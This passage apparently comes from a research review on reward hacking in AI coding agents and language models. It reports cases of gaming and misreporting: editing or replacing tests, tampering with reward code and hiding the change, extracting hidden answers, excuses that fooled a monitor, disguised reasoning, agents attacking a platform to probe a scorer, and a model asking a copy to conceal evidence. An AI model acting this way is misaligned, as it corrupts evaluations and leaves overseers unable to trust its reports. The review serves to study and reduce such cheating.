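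In the follow-up, cheating took over in four of ten runs even though the labels used for screening were perfect and the program discarded every cheat. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem were not labelled as cheating, so the model still earned points for them. It therefore kept replacing the tests, which was cheating whenever its solution was wrong.

### The arithmetic of the failed run

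The one failure with a penalty came from the detector with 90% accuracy. The training method compares 16 answers to the same problem and reinforces those that earned more than the group's average. A cheat that the detector caught earned 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 points, and a cheat that it missed earned the full 3.5. On average, cheating therefore earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest failure earned 0.5. On a problem the model couldn't solve, cheating had a higher expected reward, even though the detector caught nine cheats in ten. By about step 100, roughly a fifth of the answers were cheats, and their average reward had settled near 0.8.

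The penalty has to be more than 3, the amount a cheat gains, to make up for the cheats the detector misses. With a penalty P and 90% detection, cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9P on average. This is less than 0.5 only if P is more than 3/0.9, or about 3.33, assuming the detector never flags an honest failure. Wong and colleagues suggested a penalty of 4, which would lower the average reward for cheating to −0.1.

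In fact their 90% detector did flag honest failures, because they had flipped a tenth of all its labels. Honest failures then lose points too, and the condition becomes

P > 3 / (d − f)

where d is the share of cheats that the detector catches and f is the share of honest failures that it flags. With d at 0.9 and f at 0.1, the penalty has to exceed 3.75. A penalty of 4 would still be enough, but only just.

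The incentive to cheat also depends on how much honest attempts earn. Wong and colleagues estimate that with this detector, an honest attempt earned about 1.25 points on average when the model could solve about 35% of the problems. That is well above the 0.8 points for cheating, which helps explain why most runs with a 90% detector turned out well. By the same calculation, though, an honest attempt earns only 0.8 points on a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, and less on anything harder, so the incentive to cheat is concentrated in the hardest problems.

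Easier problems reduced cheating in the follow-up. On the standard set, where the model initially solved about 20% of problems, cheating took over in every run without a detector. On an easier set, where it initially solved 49%, cheating took over in 60% of runs. Doubling the training time on the easier set made almost no difference, so the lower rate was not just because the model took longer to find the loophole.

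### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Some of the contrast between the probe and the more accurate detector may be luck, since each had only three runs and one bad run in three isn't enough to rank them. Cheating did not take over with the penalty even when the researchers flipped 30% of the labels, though by the formula above this should have made the detector much worse.

But accuracy would be a poor guide even with many more runs, because it counts missed cheats and false alarms equally. Before training, when fewer than one answer in a thousand is a cheat, a detector that never flags anything is more than 99.9% accurate but catches no cheats. The judge in the first experiments caught roughly 85–95% of cheats but was right only about half the time overall, so it must have flagged many honest answers. Its penalty discouraged cheating, but it also took points away from good code, and the model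 learned less programming.

Whether a detector's errors follow a pattern also matters. If a detector misses one cheat in ten at random, no way of cheating is safer than any other. Real detectors make systematic mistakes, and their accuracy can fall during training. In the follow-up, Wong and colleagues used a probe trained on other kinds of deception and a judge given only a general description of reward hacking. When either supplied the penalty, cheating took over in most runs. Simulated detectors that were 70% or 90% accurate and made random errors did as well or better, even when the real detectors had been at least as accurate before training.

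Testing a judge beforehand can reveal little about how well it will work in training. In the follow-up, two judges, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, correctly classified 85.7% and 85.2% of a set of sample answers. But the model trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% after training with Qwen3 235B, and it also cheated less.

The training data for the probe in the first experiments included examples of this loophole, which gave it a further advantage. In the follow-up, Wong and colleagues trained another probe on cheating from three earlier runs. Its penalty suppressed cheating in repeats of those runs and in seven new runs.

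### How large the penalty should be

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar penalty on Qwen3-8B, which is twice the size. The model could edit both its solution and the test file. Its reward was 1 point for passing, minus λ times the detector's suspicion score, which ranged from 0 to 1. The table shows results from one of the training set-ups on new problems.

| Weight λ | Cheats as a share of passes | Honest passes as a share of attempts |
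|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 10 | 3% | 27% |

The same arithmetic explains the pattern. When λ is 0.5, a cheat flagged with full confidence still scores half a point, while an honest failure scores zero. When λ is 1, a cheat scores higher than an honest failure unless the detector flags it with full confidence. In another set-up, a weight of 2 was enough to cut cheating from 85% of passes to 2–3%. With a weight of 1, cheating disappeared after about 260 steps, so a borderline penalty may work eventually.

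Jiang and colleagues also checked solutions against a held-out set of hidden tests. With a strong penalty, 16–17% of attempts were honest and passed these tests, compared with 3–6% without a penalty. The penalty therefore made the model better at programming as well as more honest, presumably because it could no longer earn points without attempting the problem.

The prompts told the model to make the tests pass by any means necessary, so the experiment can't show how often a model would cheat under ordinary instructions. They also made the experiment a harder test of the penalty in one way, because the penalty had to overcome something close to permission to cheat.

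Jiang and colleagues trained their detector to recognise attempts at cheating whether or not they worked. Developers want to discourage failed attempts too, even though these earn no points. Training on all attempts also avoids the gap in the labels that made screening fail in Wong and colleagues' follow-up. Given one attempt at cheating and one honest answer to the same problem, detectors trained only on successful cheats rated the attempt as more suspicious in 13–65% of cases, compared with at least 96% for detectors trained on all attempts.

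Wong and colleagues tried penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6 points. The smallest did not stop cheating, and could not have even with perfect detection, because a caught cheat would still have earned 2 points. Larger penalties reduced cheating more, but a penalty can also be too large. When it rose in proportion to the probe's score, up to 6 points, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs. The penalty was so large relative to the reward for correct code that the model gained more by keeping the probe's score low than by solving problems.

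In another of their experiments, which had no planted loophole, the model wrote short biographies and earned points for detail, factual accuracy and general quality. With equal weights, training raised the share of claims supported by a reference article from 23% to 49%. When the researchers doubled the weight on detail, the share fell to 11%, and the model filled its answers with invented dates and names. True details would have earned a higher score, but invented ones were easier to produce.

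Wong and colleagues tested what they had learned about detectors on the biographies and on a medical chat in which the model could earn half marks by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. They lowered the threshold for flagging, replaced some of the hardest problems, and used either a stronger judge or a probe with screening. In the medical chat, these changes reduced agreement with mistaken patients to the level of a model trained without the half marks. In the biographies, the stronger judge reduced the rate of badly invented answers by 86 percentage points, and the probe reduced it by only 9. The researchers conclude that better detection does not replace careful design of the task, because no method eliminated reward hacking without some loss of performance.

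### Larger models

The penalty experiments used models with four and eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading coding models. Researchers have reproduced the cheating in larger models, though not reliably. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a 2026 study by Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, found consistent reward hacking in open models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to produce it in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits.

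The difference probably comes largely from how easy each loophole is to find by chance, as with the planted biases that Wang and colleagues' model never learned to exploit. This makes it risky to predict from a four-billion-parameter model how a larger one would respond to a penalty. A stronger model solves more problems honestly and has less to gain from cheating, but it may also come up with cheats that are new to its detector.

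### The reward-tampering study of 2024

An older experiment, described in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), tested a much broader ethics term and got a worse result. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misconduct. The first tasks rewarded flattering a user's political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then gave the model access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward.

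The model changed that code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of them it also hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tried this in 100,000 trials. Anthropic's researchers then added training with a preference model, which rewards helpful, honest and harmless replies, but the rate of tampering did not change significantly. Training the model not to flatter users reduced tampering substantially but did not eliminate it.

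These results are less discouraging for adding terms to the score than they first appear. The researchers never trained the model in the setting where it could edit its reward, so no term in the score could penalise tampering. They were testing whether rewarding good conduct in general would prevent a serious offence in a new setting, while Wong and colleagues penalised the offence itself. The set-up was also artificial, because the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a private space to plan. Even so, it tampered only about once in 730 trials.

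Later evidence on safety training is more favourable. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also summarises a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model that learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments went on to misbehave more widely, including by sabotage. Preventing the cheating stopped this wider misbehaviour, as did safety training on diverse situations.

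## Stating the spirit outside the score

Telling a model what the task is for and asking it not to cheat is much simpler than penalising cheating, which requires detecting it, or using a written constitution as a reward, which requires a judge. An instruction needs no weight in the score and can cover tricks that nobody has thought of, but the score doesn't reward the model for following it. The Governor of the Bank of England relied on the same kind of request when he asked banks not to book loans abroad, and nobody could tell afterwards how well it had worked. AI researchers can learn more about the effect of an instruction, because they can run the same task many times with different instructions.

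### Asking a model not to cheat

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported that leading models were cheating on its programming tasks. OpenAI's o3, for example, tried to fool the scoring program by replacing the function that tells the time. When METR asked the models about such behaviour, they acknowledged that it was not what the user wanted.

METR also tried adding instructions to the prompt. Rogero (2026) reprints the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the advocacy institute MIRI.

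| Instruction added | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

The request to use the designer's intended methods almost defines the spirit of the exercise, and it had the worst result, though it may not have made the cheating worse. All the rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be if METR had made 20 attempts with each wording, and 95% would then be only three more cheats than 80%. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating.

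o3 may be an unusually bad case. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared it with four other models and found that it hacked by far the most, often after being told not to. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* tested four models in 24 scenarios and also found large differences. Once a task became impossible, GPT-5-mini hacked the evaluation consistently, while Llama 4 Maverick rarely did. Agents often hacked even when the prompt prohibited it, and often acknowledged that they were taking a dishonest route to avoid failure. A clearer statement of the rules would not have told these agents anything they didn't know.

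More recent models still break clear rules, though perhaps less often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on cybersecurity exercises in which each task had explicit rules and an intended solution. The five models' cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4). METR found far higher rates, but on different tasks, so the gap is weak evidence of progress.

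### Tests that contradict the task

Deciding whether a model has cheated often takes manual inspection or another model's opinion. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making honest success impossible. It takes existing programming problems and alters the tests to contradict the written description. In one problem, the correct answer to a test case is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Under the instructions, the description takes priority over the tests, so a model that passes the tests must have cheated.

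One set of problems has 103 hard algorithm exercises from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, and the other has 349 repair tasks in real software projects from SWE-bench. In the version shown below, each problem includes the original test and one that contradicts it, so no straightforward program can pass both.

Zhong and colleagues tried several wordings, all of which prohibited changing the tests. The loosest asked the model to follow the description and pass all the tests. The strictest told it that if a test was flawed, it should stop and explain the flaw, and not shape the code to fit the test.

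| Problems | Model | Cheating, loose wording | Cheating, strict wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm exercises | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Algorithm exercises | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Software repair | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Software repair | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |

GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the algorithm exercises even under a wording that left out the demand to pass the tests. This weakens the objection that a model that passed the tests under the loosest wording, which asked for two incompatible things, was obeying half of its instructions.

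The strict wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on those exercises, which shows that instructions can work. But it described the exact situation the model would face and what to do about it, whereas METR's request to use the intended methods left the model to work out both. The strict wording is therefore closer to He and colleagues' criteria against boasting, which targeted a trick they had already seen, than to a general statement of purpose.

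The wording made much less difference in software repair. Zhong and colleagues found that most models cheated more when they had tools such as a text editor and a command line. They suspect this is because developers mostly train models with such tools. If so, the models learned the habit in earlier training, and a sentence in the prompt had to counteract it.

Cheating fell more when Zhong and colleagues let a model end the task by flagging it for a human. On the repair jobs, the rate dropped from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It also slightly reduced performance on the original, solvable problems, presumably because models sometimes gave up on jobs they could have finished.

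Zhong and colleagues also tried removing the opportunity to cheat. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero but made the models worse at the original problems. Making the tests read-only preserved most of the models' performance and worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests. But models could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

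### Telling an agent the goal

Instructions are more useful when a model doesn't know what the designer wants. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using text versions of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017. Several puzzles have an observed reward and a hidden one that measures what the designer wanted.

In the Boat Race puzzle, the designer wants the agent to complete laps of a circuit, but the observed reward is for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping onto one arrow tile and back. It wrote in its reasoning that it was going back and forth, but it carried on.

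The prompts normally left out the purpose of the game, so Çağatan and Zhao also told one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, where the maximum is about 45. That is a large improvement, although a related model that reasons at greater length, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored 48 without being told the goal. (The maximum is an estimate.)

Çağatan and Zhao describe the change as a move from a clear exploit to real progress. But the Instruct model's observed reward was −20 before it was told the goal and 7 afterwards. A model that was successfully gaming the score should have had a high observed reward, so this one was probably confused. Stating the purpose can correct confusion, but that is easier than getting a model to give up an exploit that raises its score.

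### Instructions against a training reward

All these experiments tested finished models. During training, the score keeps changing the model, so an instruction that works at first may not last.

Çağatan and Zhao trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. In one puzzle, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the designer wants the agent to always avoid it. Çağatan and Zhao added a prompt telling the model to consider unexplored areas and to question whether the obvious move was best. The model explored more at first, then found the shortcut and settled on it. This shows how a reward can weaken the effect of an instruction, but it doesn't test stating the spirit, because the prompt never called the shortcut wrong.

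Telling a model not to do something may even make it learn the behaviour sooner. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which small Llama models earned points for following writing rules, plus a secret bonus for using the word "silver". Some prompts told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours. A one-billion-parameter model was using "silver" in most of its answers by step 41 of training with that instruction, and by step 64 without it. For a three-billion-parameter model, the figures were steps 53 and 66.

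Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made the word "silver" more likely, and that small models handle "do not" poorly. This is plausible, but the company reports only one result for each model and instruction. The instruction also hinted at the hidden word, which a general request not to cheat wouldn't do. Prime Intellect sells training services and promotes them in the same article, so the result needs to be replicated independently before anyone relies on it.

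The company also tried adding to the score a check that no word in the answer contained a "v", since "silver" does. This encouraged the hack. The model struggled to earn more from the writing rules because so many words contain a "v", so the bonus became the easiest way to raise its total. An added term that directly penalises the trick can therefore still fail if it also makes honest work less rewarding.

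Larger models can also learn to put the score ahead of instructions. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research that gave o3 information about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training progressed.

Some researchers have instead tried *inoculation prompting*, which means telling a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. Anthropic tried it in the study in which a model that learned to cheat on code went on to misbehave more widely. The idea is that a model with permission to cheat isn't disobeying anyone, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience. Rogero reports that the method reduced the wider misbehaviour, but that it has gaps and nobody understands well why it works. The same reasoning suggests a danger in stating the spirit of a task while leaving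 the score open to abuse. If the model cheats anyway and earns the points, training rewards it for ignoring what the developer asked.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for getting a model to report its own violations. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a second output, the *confession*. The model has to list the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, say whether it met both the letter and the spirit of each, and note any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

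In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the lengths didn't match. The labels might have fooled a careless judge. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

The separation matters because a model that loses points for admitting a cheat has a reason to deny it. In Wong and colleagues' coding experiments, a cheat scored 3.5 points and an honest failure 0.5. If the developer subtracted 3 points for every admission, a model that cheated and admitted it would get 0.5, while one that cheated and lied successfully would keep 3.5. Training would therefore favour lying. If the confession is rewarded separately, the cheat scores 3.5 whether or not the model admits it, so the model gains nothing on the task by denying it.

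Developers face a similar problem with the notes a model writes while reasoning. These notes can reveal cheating, but according to Rogero, a model that loses reward for what its notes reveal can learn to disguise them and go on cheating.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That total includes cases with nothing to confess, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. It would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, for instance over ambiguous instructions.

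The confession reward is itself a proxy, so the model might game it too. OpenAI tested this by using a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. As Goodhart's law predicts, the weak judge's ratings of the answers rose while a stronger judge's ratings fell. But the confessions became more accurate over the same period, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

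OpenAI's explanation is that giving a truthful account with evidence is usually easier than inventing a false one that convinces the judge. This was true in its experiment but may not hold for complicated work. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Opus 4.1 once defended code that contradicted its task by claiming that the code preserved compatibility with older software. Claude Opus 4, which was checking for cheating, accepted the excuse. Models used as monitors caught 86–89% of cheats on the algorithm exercises but only 42–65% on the software repairs. A model trained to confess might therefore learn that such excuses are rewarded as much as the truth.

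Confessions also do nothing to prevent cheating, as OpenAI acknowledges. A developer who wants to reduce cheating has to act on the confessions, and some ways of doing so would undermine the separation. If she discards every answer to which the model confesses, the only cheats that still influence training are the ones it hides. It is safer to use confessions to find loopholes in the tasks and close them. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, done with relatively little computation and data, and all these results come from its own researchers.

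### How to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating

Recent models still cheat enough to be difficult to evaluate. METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

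METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours. Counting cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

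The estimates differ mainly because they treat the spirit of the tasks differently. Someone who cares only about passing the tests would use the highest figure, while someone who wants working software would use one of the others. METR adds that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so even the lowest figure partly depends on how METR phrased its instructions.

Agents can also go far outside a task in pursuit of its score. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), as quoted in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked.

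METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company, and OpenAI had avoided penalising the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, which reduced the pressure to hide its intentions. But in some of those incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR therefore warns that if a future model shows much less misbehaviour, it may only have learned to avoid detection.
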